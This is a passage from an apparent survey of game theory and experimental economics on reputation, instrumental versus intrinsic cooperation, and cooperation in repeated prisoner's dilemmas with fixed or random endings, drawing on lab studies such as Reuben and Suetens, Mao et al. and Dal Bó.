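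Cox and colleagues cite a 1994 chain-store game experiment in which Jung, Kagel and Levin also found departures that homemade priors could not explain. In *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, Schmidt (1994) fitted several modified versions of the theory to the data from both lending experiments. Some fitted well, but the size of the modification needed varied between designs with no consistent pattern. This is a serious weakness, because a theory that needs a new adjustment for each experiment is little help in predicting the results of the next one.

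The theory's broad prediction of early trust and late default has held up much better than its exact probabilities, and people could produce that pattern without reasoning as the theory assumes. In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000) proposed that lenders learn from what has happened to earlier lenders, without thinking about types of borrower, while some borrowers understand this and "teach" them to lend by repaying.

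A later version of Camerer, Ho and Chong's teaching model predicted 76% of the choices in data they had set aside, slightly more than the 72% predicted by a version of the equilibrium theory that allows for mistakes. But to fit the data, the equilibrium version had to assume that 91% of ordinary borrowers were thought to act like honest ones, and it missed the sharp rise in defaults in the last two rounds. The teaching model predicted that rise, although it underestimated defaults in the final round.

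The theory also fails to predict a difference between one long-term partner and a series of new ones. Kreps and Wilson noted that their solution is the same if a single competitor has every chance to enter. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports that in laboratory chain-store and buyer-seller games, long-term partners challenged the player with the reputation significantly more often than new partners did.

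The proposed explanation is that real players are more predictable than the theory requires, so testing a player's behavior gives useful information. A long-term partner who gives up some payoff to run the test can use the result in later rounds, whereas a one-time partner's sacrifice benefits only later partners. A series of one-time partners may therefore leave a reputation untested for longer.

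### When partners can't see clearly what happened

In the lending game described so far, one default permanently destroys a borrower's reputation. But a borrower can miss a payment by accident, for example when it gets lost in the post. Schmidt added such errors to the game by assuming that borrowers sometimes make a move they didn't intend and that lenders can't tell when this has happened.

A good reputation can survive a default if borrowers sometimes default by accident. Suppose 5% of intended moves come out reversed, lenders think a borrower is 90% likely to be committed to repaying, and opportunists currently intend to repay half the time. After a default, lenders think she is about 47% likely to be committed, instead of zero, because nearly half of the defaults at this point are accidents by committed borrowers.

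But errors also make it harder for opportunists to imitate the committed type perfectly. If both types always intended to repay, a lender would blame any default on bad luck, and the borrower's reputation would not change. An opportunist could then default without losing the next loan, so she would no longer intend to repay. Schmidt proved that when one more round follows, she can always intend to repay only in the special case where the next lender is exactly undecided about whether to lend.

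This raises the question of how much a reputation is worth over a very long relationship when partners see outcomes imperfectly. The best-known answer builds on a counting argument in Kreps and Wilson's paper. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. If the chain then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the chain likes fighting. Starting from 0.1, three fights raise this probability to at least 0.8, and then nobody enters. A chain that always fights therefore meets at most three entrants, however many towns there are.

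Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general theorem of this kind in 1989. Suppose a patient player faces an endless series of one-time partners, who think there is some chance that the player is committed to a particular action. In any equilibrium, the player then earns almost as much as if it could openly bind itself to that action. In the chain-store example, suppose the game continues after each town with probability 0.99. In the worst case, the chain fights in the first three towns, earning 0 in each, and then earns 5 in every later town. Its weighted average is 0.99³ × 5, or about 4.85 per town, compared with 2 from sharing.

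The theorem is stronger than the 1982 results in that it does not depend on choosing a particular equilibrium or excluding implausible beliefs. It also allows partners to suspect many other committed types.

Reputation does not protect a borrower the way it protects a chain store, because she cannot show that she repays until someone lends to her. A chain store gets the chance to fight whenever a competitor doubts that it will and enters the market. If lenders need at least a 50% chance of repayment and believe that only the 10% of borrowers committed to repaying would repay a first loan, they never lend, and she never gets to change their minds. This is a Nash equilibrium however patient she is.

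In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to partners who see only an imperfect sign of what the player did, such as whether a product worked. A player who always acts like the committed type produces outcomes that match that type's, so partners who predict something else will keep being wrong until they eventually correct their predictions.

That result concerns the player's average payoff, measured from the start. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that an opportunist's reputation itself eventually disappears. In any equilibrium, partners of an opportunist become almost certain in the long run that the player is one. The theorem applies when partners see only noisy outcomes, a long enough run of outcomes would reveal how the player behaves, and an opportunist would like to depart from the committed type's action.

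The reason is similar to the one in Schmidt's game. If partners were convinced that an opportunist would always act like the committed type, they would ignore an occasional bad outcome, so she would cheat. But occasional cheating makes her outcomes slightly worse on average than a committed player's, and over enough rounds partners can detect the difference.

Customers can take a very long time to learn that a firm is opportunistic. Suppose a committed firm's products work 90% of the time, and products made by cutting corners work 70% of the time. Customers start out 90% sure that a firm is committed, and they know how often opportunistic firms cut corners. If an opportunistic firm cuts corners in every round, their confidence falls to 10% after about 29 rounds of typical outcomes. If it cuts corners in only one round out of ten, this takes about 2,100 rounds.

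The two theorems are therefore compatible. A patient opportunist can earn nearly the full value of a good reputation over the part of the future that matters to her, and still lose that reputation eventually. The loss also depends on partners being sure that the player is always the same person. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* models a player who may occasionally be replaced without partners noticing, as when a restaurant changes hands. However much partners learned about the last owner, they can never be certain that the present one is an opportunist, so the incentive to maintain a good reputation can last indefinitely.

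## Telling instrumental cooperators from those who would cooperate anyway

Lenders learn little from repayments that both honest borrowers and opportunists would make. The last round should reveal more, since no later rounds are at stake, but even a willing cooperator may defect in that round because she expects her partner to defect.

Reuben and Suetens point out that asking players what they expect rarely shows which kind of cooperator they are, because both kinds may expect defection at the end and respond by defecting. Comparing long-term partners with strangers, as Andreoni and Miller did, has the same problem, because willing cooperators would also cooperate more with a long-term partner if they expected better treatment in return.

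### Two answers for every round

Reuben and Suetens solved this by having players choose their moves before they knew whether the game was over. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and a random draw decided whether another round would follow. In each round, the first mover made one choice to apply if the game went on and another to apply if that round was the last. The second mover made four choices, a response to cooperation and a response to defection in each case. The experimenters then made the draw and carried out the choices that applied. Players never saw their partner's other choices.

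A second mover in this game knows her partner's choice before she makes her own. If she returns cooperation in earlier rounds but not in the last, fear of betrayal cannot explain the difference. If she returns it in the last round too, she is not cooperating only for the sake of later rounds.

The 2009 working paper covers economics students at Tilburg University and students of other subjects at Northwestern University, who played with either a high or a low payoff for mutual cooperation. In all three versions, the game was likely to end too soon for cooperation to make sense between two players who each knew the other was purely self-interested. So a self-interested player had a reason to cooperate only if she thought some partners were not purely self-interested.

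| | Tilburg | Northwestern, high payoff | Northwestern, low payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of second movers | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Temptation, g | 1.57 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| Chance of another round | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Return cooperation only if the game goes on | 33% | 31% | 27% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% | 23% | 10% |
| Always defect | 44% | 28% | 60% |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 4% | 0% |
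| Other combinations | 13% | 14% | 2% |
| Mutual cooperation if the game goes on | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| Mutual cooperation in the last round | 4% | 10% | 0% |

About 30% of second movers' strategies were purely instrumental in each version. At Northwestern, the higher payoff for mutual cooperation hardly changed that share but more than doubled the share who reciprocated to the end. Each version had about thirty second movers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the 6% at Tilburg is about two people.

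The published version of the paper lists every combination of choices that the Tilburg students made. When the game was going to continue, 48% of second movers returned cooperation, but only 14% did so both then and in the last round. So an observer who saw a second mover return cooperation in an earlier round should have given her about a 29% chance of doing so in the last round too.

Making choices for hypothetical cases might lead people to think more strategically than usual. Reuben and Suetens checked this with 60 further pairs who knew before each round whether it was the last. In half of these pairs, the second mover also saw the first mover's actual move before responding, which is the most natural version of the game. Behaviour was much the same. But only eight second movers in that version met a cooperative partner in a last round, so the check provides little evidence about this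 case, which is the most important one.

### Motive and expectation

The same data can show how much of the end-game effect comes from opportunism and how much from players expecting opportunism. Reuben and Suetens combined the first movers' choices for one case with the second movers' choices for the other and calculated how often both would have cooperated. The results for Tilburg follow.

| | First movers choose as if the game goes on | First movers choose as if it is the last round |
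|---|---|---|
| **Second movers choose as if the game goes on** | 33% | 13% |
| **Second movers choose as if it is the last round** | 10% | 4% |

Changing only the second movers' choices lowers mutual cooperation from 33% to 10%, an effect of their motives. Changing only the first movers' choices lowers it from 33% to 13%. Reuben and Suetens attribute this second effect to expectations, because second movers rarely cooperated with a defector. A first mover had little hope of exploiting her partner, so even if she cared only about her own payoff, she had a reason to cooperate if she expected him to reciprocate. We can infer what she expected from her switch to defection, but not whether she was a willing cooperator.

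At Northwestern, which of the two causes mattered more depended on the payoff. With the high payoff, the second movers' motives alone would have lowered mutual cooperation from 25% to 20%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the first movers' expectations alone would have lowered it to 15%. With the low payoff, motives alone would have lowered it from 10% to 1%, and expectations alone would not have lowered it.

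Reuben and Suetens describe the first movers in the high-payoff version as too pessimistic, which is doubtful if those first movers cared only about their own earnings. Cooperating in the last round would have earned them 23 points if the second mover also cooperated and 6 if not, while defecting earned at least 15. Cooperating would therefore have earned more on average only if more than 53% of second movers returned it, and at most 41% would have.

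In the published version, Reuben and Suetens divide up the fall in the overall cooperation rate at Tilburg, which was 32.9 percentage points.

| Cause | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| First movers expected defection | 18.6 |
| Second movers had cooperated only for the sake of later rounds | 13.6 |
| Second movers reacted to more defection by first movers | 0.8 |

More than half of the fall in cooperation therefore came from people who expected others to be opportunistic. They were right, since only about 21% of second movers would have returned cooperation in the last round. The size of an end-game effect is a poor measure of how many opportunists there are, because a few can make many others defect.

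### Favours in a known last round

In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) separated the motives with a game of favours. In each round, a computer proposed a payoff for each of two players. The two payoffs always added up to at least zero, but one could be negative. If either player rejected the proposal, both got nothing. A player who accepted a loss was doing the other a favour, perhaps in the hope of getting one back.

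Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) report in the working paper that 132 New York University students each played ten such games. Some had a new partner for every game, and others kept the same one throughout. Half of the sessions included an announcement when a game reached its last round.

| | Losses accepted before the last round | Losses accepted in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| New partners, last round announced | 19.4% | 11.2% |
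| New partners, no announcement | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Same partner, last round announced | 22.5% | 24.1% |
| Same partner, no announcement | 19.7% | 23.9% |

Players did fewer favours only when they knew both that the round was the last and that they would then get a new partner. Pairs who stayed together kept doing favours in the last round of a game, which did not end their relationship.

Cabral and colleagues classify 74.2% of the students as strictly selfish because, in a statistical test on each person's decisions, only that person's own payoff helped to predict acceptance. This figure is probably too high because it includes anyone whose concern for the partner was too weak or irregular for the test to detect. In the top row of the table, more than half of the favours continued after the announcement. Some of these may have been careless acceptances of small losses, but it is hard to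 attribute them all to calculation about the future.

Experimenters can also keep people from planning for a later interaction by not telling them about it. In *You always meet twice*, pairs played a trust game twice, but some players learned about the second game only after the first. If these players returned a partner's trust in the first game, they could not have been doing so to benefit in the second. The experimenters found that people rewarded this kind of reciprocity, and that they expected partners who knew they would meet again to behave strategically.

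### Instrumental cooperation that never pays

The Tilburg second movers who cooperated only while the game continued had a sensible reason to do so. According to Reuben and Suetens, a self-interested second mover earns more by cooperating in this way than by always defecting if more than 2.8% of first movers will reciprocate even in the last round. Against the actual first movers, the two strategies earned almost the same, 48.0 and 48.1 points.

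Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, then designed a game in which this behaviour never raises a player's expected earnings. Pairs played one round and then, with a probability of one half, a second and final round. T, R, P and S were 50, 37, 25 and 9 points. A second mover who returned cooperation in the first round gave up 13 points. She could gain at most 25 points in the second round, if the first mover cooperated there only because she had cooperated earlier. That round had a 50% chance of happening, so her expected gain was at most 12.5 points, and always defecting was better whatever she believed about her partner.

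Even after at least ten repetitions of this game, 19% of second movers' strategies returned cooperation in the first round and defected in the second. The share was 6% when mutual cooperation earned only 30 points, so that returning cooperation meant giving up 20. People seem to have responded to how much they would give up. Carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation, because defecting in the first round and reciprocating in the second would have been a mistake that lost fewer points, yet people chose it only 3% of the time.

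Reuben and Suetens suggest that these players were following a habit that works well in ordinary life, where people often meet again. The players may instead have slightly disliked earning more than a cooperative partner. They might then cooperate in the first round, where doing so lowers their earnings by as little as half a point on balance, but not in the second, where it lowers them by 13. In either case, players who stop cooperating when no further rounds remain need not have planned to exploit their partner at the end.

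### Twenty days of the same game

A willing cooperator may also change her mind after enough bad experiences, and an hour-long experiment can easily be too short to show this. The experiment by Mao and colleagues ran for twenty days, which was long enough to observe such a change, and unravelling stopped after about a week.

Mao and colleagues worked out which strategy each person used in each game. Of the 94 people who completed the experiment, 58 went from cooperating throughout to defecting in the last round, and many later began defecting at least one round earlier. The other 36, or 38%, kept to grim trigger in at least 80% of their games after the first week, and so almost never defected first. From the second day on, these 36 earned clearly less than the others.

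Two other pieces of evidence support this estimate. Between 15% and 20% of games contained no defection, which is consistent with the 16% (0.4 × 0.4) expected if partners are matched at random and 40% of people never defect first. In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had deliberately resisted defecting first, and 33 of them were among the 36.

Mao and colleagues call them "resilient cooperators" and argue that they stopped the unravelling. To see how this could work, suppose 40% of players use grim trigger and all the others start defecting in the same round. Since g and ℓ are both 1 in this game, a self-interested newcomer can expect the following totals.

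| Round in which the others start to defect | Newcomer defects one round before them | Newcomer waits until round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.8 |

At first, players earn more by defecting just before the others do. But each round earlier that they defect also loses them a round of cooperation with the 40% who are resilient cooperators and would have continued. Once the others defect in round 7, a player earns more by waiting until round 10, so players have no reason to defect much earlier. In the experiment, the players who were not resilient cooperators started to defect at about round 8.2 on average.

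Mao and colleagues simulated 100 players to see what would happen over a longer period. Some players, the resilient cooperators, always used grim trigger, and the rest learned from their partners' past play which strategy was likely to earn most. Without resilient cooperators, defection moved back to round 1 within 400 games, but when they made up 40% of players, cooperation was still stable after 4,000 games. Cooperation eventually disappeared if their share was below about 10%.

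One can get the same number by hand. Suppose a share *a* of players are resilient cooperators and everyone else always defects. A player who waits until round 10 to defect earns 11 against a resilient cooperator and −1 against anyone else. If she always defects, she earns 2 against a resilient cooperator and 0 against anyone else. Waiting is better if 9*a* > 1 − *a*, or *a* > 10%. The same reasoning gives a critical share of ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ) for other payoffs and lengths, so a smaller minority of resilient cooperators is enough to make waiting worthwhile in a longer game.

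Mao and colleagues programmed the resilient cooperators in their simulation never to give up, so it cannot show that real ones would last for thousands of games. It does explain why, if they did, a self-interested majority might keep cooperating for most of each game.

Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, found a similar dependence in games where people pay into a common fund. In their model, selfish players contribute early because this leads reciprocal players to contribute later. This incentive weakens as the end approaches. It exists even if everyone knows who is selfish.

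Willing cooperators also seem to raise cooperation when players don't know which round will be the last. In *Social Preferences under the Shadow of the Future* (2023), Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi ran experiments with 1,074 people and found that groups of prosocial people cooperated substantially more than groups of selfish people.

### Why one session finds too many willing cooperators

On the first day of Mao and colleagues' experiment, the 36 resilient cooperators and the other 58 players cooperated at similar rates and earned about the same. Many of the 58 started out using grim trigger too. An experimenter who stopped after one session of twenty games would have counted many of them as committed cooperators.

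Some of these people presumably needed time to notice that they could earn more by defecting late. Others had meant to cooperate and gave up. One wrote that it "became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again", and described defecting at first in round 10, later in round 9 and finally in round 8.

People also started each day more trusting than they had ended the previous one. Cooperation was about 17 percentage points higher in round 9, and about 14 points higher in round 10, in the first game of a day than in the last game of the previous day. People in a single-session experiment are therefore both inexperienced and fresh.

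In the 2018 experiment by Reuben and Suetens, the share of second movers who reciprocated in both rounds did not fall with practice. It rose from 11% to 14% in the version with the higher payoff for mutual cooperation and stayed at 14% in the other. One plausible reason is that a second mover already knows her partner's move, so she cannot be cheated in that round. In the game used by Mao and colleagues, both players moved at once, and a willing cooperator learned that her partner had defected in round 10 only after she had cooperated herself.

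People's motives remain uncertain even after four weeks of cooperation. In the survey, some people mentioned the other player's welfare, and others fairness or guilt. Some said only that they cooperated with anyone who cooperated. But several said that cooperation was rational because the experiment was so long. Partners were anonymous, but players could have worked out that they would meet the same people again, so some may have hoped to keep the whole group cooperative. These people would be instrumental cooperators with a longer horizon than a single game. However, games without any defection were about as common towards the end of the experiment as before, even though players had little future cooperation left to protect.

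### What cooperation at the end is worth to people

The share of people who would cooperate anyway also depends on what it costs them. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied this cost by making the payoffs shrink during the game. Ninety students at the University of British Columbia played eight five-round games. Each round's payoffs were three quarters of the previous round's for some students and one quarter for others. In the first round, defecting on a cooperator paid 600 points (two Canadian dollars) more than cooperating.

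| | Payoffs shrink to 3/4 each round | Payoffs shrink to 1/4 each round |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting on a cooperator in round 5 | 190 points | 2 points |
| Cooperation in round 1 | 41% | 27% |
| Cooperation in round 5 | 12% | 23% |

When payoffs shrink quickly, people have less reason to cooperate at the start to gain from later rounds, because those rounds are worth little. Yet cooperation in round 5 was almost twice as common when payoffs shrank quickly as when they shrank slowly, even though purely self-interested players should defect in that round however small the gain.

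The cooperation was too consistent for carelessness about tiny sums to explain it. When both players had cooperated in round 4 of the fast-shrinking game, they cooperated 93% of the time in round 5. Cooperation also depended on the partner's last choice, so it does not seem to come from a sense of duty to cooperate whatever the partner does. Students who had cooperated in round 1 of that game cooperated in 83% of their later choices if the partner had just cooperated, but in 18% if the partner had just defected.

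Chakraborty fitted a statistical model that allows for four kinds of people, any of whom may also cooperate for the sake of later rounds. The ranges cover different versions of the model.

| Type | What the person cares about | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only their own payoff | 40–49% |
| Efficiency-seeking | Their own payoff, plus a fixed satisfaction from mutual cooperation | 36–45% |
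| Altruistic | Their own payoff and part of the partner's | 6–20% |
| Dutiful | Their own payoff, plus a fixed satisfaction from cooperating whatever the partner does | 1–4% |

The efficiency-seeking group is similar in size to the resilient cooperators, but these estimates also show that its members value mutual cooperation at about 300 points, or one dollar. That easily outweighs a 2-point gain from defecting in the last round, and it outweighs a 190-point gain if they are confident enough that their partner will cooperate. It would not outweigh a 600-point gain, so a member who cooperates to the end of a game with small stakes would defect in the last round of one with large stakes.

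## How an uncertain end sustains cooperation

Two purely selfish players can cooperate, even if each knows the other is selfish, provided they are unsure in the right way about which round will be the last. In the simplest case, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability δ, which both players know.

### The condition for cooperation

If both players use grim trigger, each earns 1 in the present round, has a chance δ of earning 1 in the next, a chance δ² of earning 1 in the round after that, and so on. The expected total is

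1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ),

which is also the expected number of rounds. A player who defects now gets 1 + g and then nothing, because the partner defects for the rest of the game. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Defecting gains a player g now but gives up 1 in every later round. The player expects δ/(1 − δ) further rounds, so cooperation holds if that number is at least g.

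δ must be at least 0.5 when g = 1, as in the online game of Mao and colleagues, and at least 0.61 when g = 1.57, as in the Tilburg game of Reuben and Suetens.

| δ | Cooperate throughout | Defect at once, g = 1 | Defect at once, g = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.57 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.57 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 2 | 2.57 |

Reuben and Suetens set δ at 0.6, so their game fell just short of the condition.

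In every round, a player expects the same number of further rounds, so if cooperating is worthwhile in round 1, it is still worthwhile in round 50. She cooperates even in the last round, because she doesn't know it is the last. The threat behind grim trigger is also credible. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect from then on, and the best reply is to defect too. The plans are therefore subgame perfect.

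Always defecting is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. If a player's partner will defect no matter what, she loses ℓ each time she cooperates and gains nothing later. When δ is high, games with no fixed end also have equilibria with almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0 on average. The condition identifies the games in which selfish players can cooperate, but they may still defect in those games.

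### Kinds of uncertainty that don't help

A random end makes no difference in theory if both players know the latest round the game can reach. *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019) used such a game, which could last from 7 to 17 rounds. If the players reach round 17, they know it is the last, so they defect. In round 16 they don't know whether another round will follow, but they know they would both defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1, just as it does with a fixed end.

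Strictly speaking, this applies to every laboratory experiment. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, cite an objection by Selten and two colleagues that subjects know the experimenter cannot go on forever, so backward induction applies regardless of the die roll. The logic is sound, but a distant limit gives players very little reason to act on it. If δ is 0.75 and everyone knows the laboratory will close after round 50, the chance of getting that far is less than one in a million. With g = 1, a player facing grim trigger does best by defecting only in round 50, but at the start of the game the expected gain over cooperating throughout is less than a millionth of a point. In the game that Bruttel and colleagues used, by contrast, the chance of reaching round 17 was 11%.

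A continuation probability that falls over time causes a similar problem. Suppose that δ is 0.9 for the first 20 rounds and 0.3 after that, that both players know this, and that g and ℓ are both 1. From round 21 on, δ is too low to support cooperation, so both will defect. In round 20 there is a 90% chance of another round, but both will defect in that round whatever happens now, so they defect in round 20 too. The same reasoning applies to round 19 and to every earlier round. A high chance of meeting again therefore sustains cooperation only if the players also expect to have a reason to cooperate when they meet.

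*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) describes two cases in which cooperation can survive low values of δ. Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta studied games in which players choose how much to cooperate, as when two firms each decide how far to hold back production. As δ falls, these players can cooperate on a smaller scale, which makes defecting less tempting, and some cooperation lasts if δ doesn't fall too fast. Michael Baye and Dennis Jansen studied games in which δ varies at random and players see its current value before each round. Players can defect when δ is low and return to cooperation when it is high, as long as low values are very rare.

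Cooperation can survive in earlier rounds even if players recognise the last round when they reach it. Suppose they learn at the start of each round whether it is the last, which is in effect how Reuben and Suetens separated choices for the last round from choices for other rounds. Selfish players then defect in the last round. But in any earlier round they still expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds in which both will cooperate, so the condition on δ doesn't change. The proof that selfish players defect in every round requires them to know in advance which round will be the last.

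### Nearly knowing the last round

Even players who know roughly when a game will end can cooperate if they aren't sure what the other knows. Suppose a game can last any number of rounds, with each length 90% as likely as the one before. Before it starts, Ann and Ben each receive a private hint that narrows the length to two consecutive numbers.

| Actual length | Ann's hint | Ben's hint |
|---|---|---|
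| 12 | 12 or 13 | 11 or 12 |
| 13 | 12 or 13 | 13 or 14 |
| 14 | 14 or 15 | 13 or 14 |
| 15 | 14 or 15 | 15 or 16 |

If the game has 12 rounds, Ann knows that it will end by round 13, but she thinks it may have 13 rounds. If it had 13, Ben would think it might have 14, and if it had 14, Ann would think it might have 15. This chain never stops, so there is no round by which it is common knowledge that the game will be over.

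Let g and ℓ both be 0.5. Suppose each player cooperates until the partner defects or until the hint shows that the current round is the last. Ann's hardest choice comes in round 12. If there is no 13th round, Ben knows it and defects, so she loses 0.5 by cooperating. If there is a 13th round, Ben will cooperate in it as long as she cooperates now. Cooperating then gets her 1 now and 1.5 later, instead of 1.5 now and nothing later, so she gains 1. The odds are 10 to 9 against a 13th round, but on average she is about 0.2 better off cooperating. The plan is an equilibrium in which nobody defects before the last round.

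Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that much less uncertainty is enough in a sufficiently long game. In his theorem, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, which is one round in an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Nearly always, they know the exact number, know that they both know it, and so on for many levels, but not infinitely many. For example, in a game of about 1,000 rounds, they might know the exact length 99% of the time, with ten levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge. The length is also rarely far from its average. Even so, if the game is long enough, it has subgame perfect equilibria with payoffs close to those of full cooperation, or to those of almost any other outcome that gives each player more than the other could hold them to. As with doubts about rationality, backward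 induction cannot reach the start of a long game if the players' knowledge about each other's knowledge stops after ten levels.

Salmi analyses a more familiar kind of private knowledge, in which people know when they themselves will leave. Two partners each have the same chance of staying for another round, and the relationship ends when either leaves. Each learns her own leaving date at the start but not the other's. Salmi finds that, when g equals ℓ, they can cooperate under exactly the same condition as two partners who know nothing about the end. Someone who will leave after round 10 defects in round 10. But she has a reason to cooperate in round 9, because she thinks her partner is probably staying longer and that he will cooperate in round 10 if she cooperates now.

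Cooperation is harder to sustain when one event, such as the collapse of their employer, ends the relationship for both colleagues. Suppose each has a 90% chance of having heard the date of the collapse, independently of the other. In the second-to-last round, a colleague who knows the date expects that the other probably knows it too and will defect in the last round anyway. If both planned to cooperate until the last round, a colleague who knew the date would do better by defecting one round earlier.

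Salmi proves that colleagues can still cooperate for most of a long relationship if those who are informed defect with some probability in each of the last few rounds, much as opportunistic borrowers do in the lending game. A colleague who is still cooperating then seems more likely to be uninformed. With g and ℓ both equal to 1, Salmi's condition gives the following chances that a colleague will still be cooperating if the other has not defected first.

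| Rounds left | Chance that a colleague is still cooperating |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With these payoffs, an informed player who cooperates gives up 1 in the current round and earns 2 in the next if the colleague cooperates in both rounds. Cooperating breaks even when the chance of the colleague doing so is one half, which is why the figures in the table halve every two rounds. The last 10% are colleagues who were never informed.

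If the employer had announced the date to everyone, the same two people would have defected from the first day. Salmi suggests that organisations facing big changes may preserve more teamwork by telling employees privately than by announcing the changes publicly. That advice assumes that people reach the cooperative equilibrium, but they might equally settle on defection.

### The first experiments with a random end

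In 1978 Roth and J. Keith Murnighan ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment with a random end. With their payoffs, g and ℓ were both 0.5, so cooperation was an equilibrium if δ was at least 1/3. In the first round, 19% of subjects cooperated when δ was 0.105, 30% when it was 0.5 and 36% when it was 0.895. Cooperation rose with δ, as expected, but the effect was small. In their 1983 follow-up the effect was inconsistent, with first-round cooperation of 18%, 37% and 29% at the same three values of δ. Roth later called the results "equivocal".

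The design had several weaknesses. Subjects weren't told that they were playing against an experimenter following a fixed strategy. They played only one supergame at each value of δ. They also weren't paid in proportion to their points. Instead, a prize went to the best player, which gave them a reason to care about finishing ahead of others.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette investigated how much the lack of practice mattered. They pooled data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 subjects, and estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with the 1978 payoffs.

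| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a first supergame | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for a seventh supergame | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for a fifteenth supergame | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The estimates for a first supergame are well above what Roth and Murnighan observed, but the effect of δ is about as weak as in their experiment. With practice, the effect becomes more than four times as large, as people learn to cooperate when δ is high and defect when it is low.

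### Random and fixed endings of the same length

A higher δ also makes games longer, and people might cooperate more in long games for reasons unrelated to the uncertain end. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated the effect of length from that of uncertainty by comparing random and fixed endings with the same expected length. Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play games that continued with probability 1/2 or 3/4, or that lasted exactly two or four rounds. Embrey and colleagues later reanalysed the four-round games. Everyone also played some single rounds. No student met the same partner in two supergames, and after each round of the random games, a randomly chosen student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone to decide whether the game continued.

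The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three supergames of each kind.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random end, δ = 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random end, δ = 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |

When people knew the game would last four rounds, they cooperated in the last round about as rarely as in single-round games (9% to 10%). In round 4 of the game with a random end, people cooperated more than three times as often. Cooperation in that game fell to about 25% by round 7 but was back above 30% in rounds 11 and 12, with no sign of an end-game effect.

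Players already cooperated more in the random game in round 1, when both games had the same expected number of rounds ahead. The reason was not that they expected the random game to last longer. When Dal Bó separately asked people to estimate the length of such a game, 93% gave the correct number or a lower one.

Riskiness, the measure that Embrey and colleagues used for games with a known end, cannot explain the difference either. Dal Bó and Fréchette give the corresponding formula for a random end, and it is the same formula with the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), in place of H:

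p = ℓ / ((1/(1 − δ) − 1) + ℓ − g).

A game with δ = 3/4 is therefore exactly as risky as a four-round game with the same payoffs. The games differ because only players in the four-round game can defect just before a known end, an option that this measure of risk does not include.

Dal Bó also tested the condition on δ more directly by using two similar sets of payoffs. Cooperation required a δ of at least 0.54 with the first set (g = 1.17) and at least 0.45 with the second (g = 0.83). When δ was 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. In single-round games, the second set did not produce more mutual cooperation than the first.

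So people responded to the condition, but many did not cooperate when it held. Even with δ = 3/4, nearly half of all rounds ended in mutual defection. Cooperation also depended strongly on what people had just played. In games with δ = 1/2, cooperation was 38% among students who had come from games with δ = 3/4, and 15% among those who had come from single rounds. The second group seem to have kept defecting out of habit, or because they expected others to defect, in a game with more than one possible equilibrium.

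### A comparison that found little difference

Normann and Wallace compared four ending rules at Royal Holloway, University of London, with ten pairs of students in each group. Every game lasted at least 22 rounds. The payoffs gave g ≈ 0.44 and ℓ ≈ 0.67, so cooperation required a δ of at least 0.31.

| What the students knew about the end | Cooperation in rounds 1 to 22 |
|---|---|
| The game has exactly 22 rounds | 41.8% |
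| The game has at least 22 rounds | 51.1% |
| After round 22, each further round has a chance of 1/6 | 60.0% |
| After round 22, each further round has a chance of 5/6 | 61.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The last two groups behaved almost identically, although they should have differed most. Selfish players can cooperate throughout if the chance of another round after round 22 is 5/6. If it is 1/6, they cannot cooperate after round 22, and by the argument about a falling δ they cannot cooperate in the first 22 rounds either.

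The ending rule did affect cooperation at the end of the game. Students who knew that round 22 was the last cooperated significantly less in rounds 20, 21 and 22, and the other groups showed no comparable fall.

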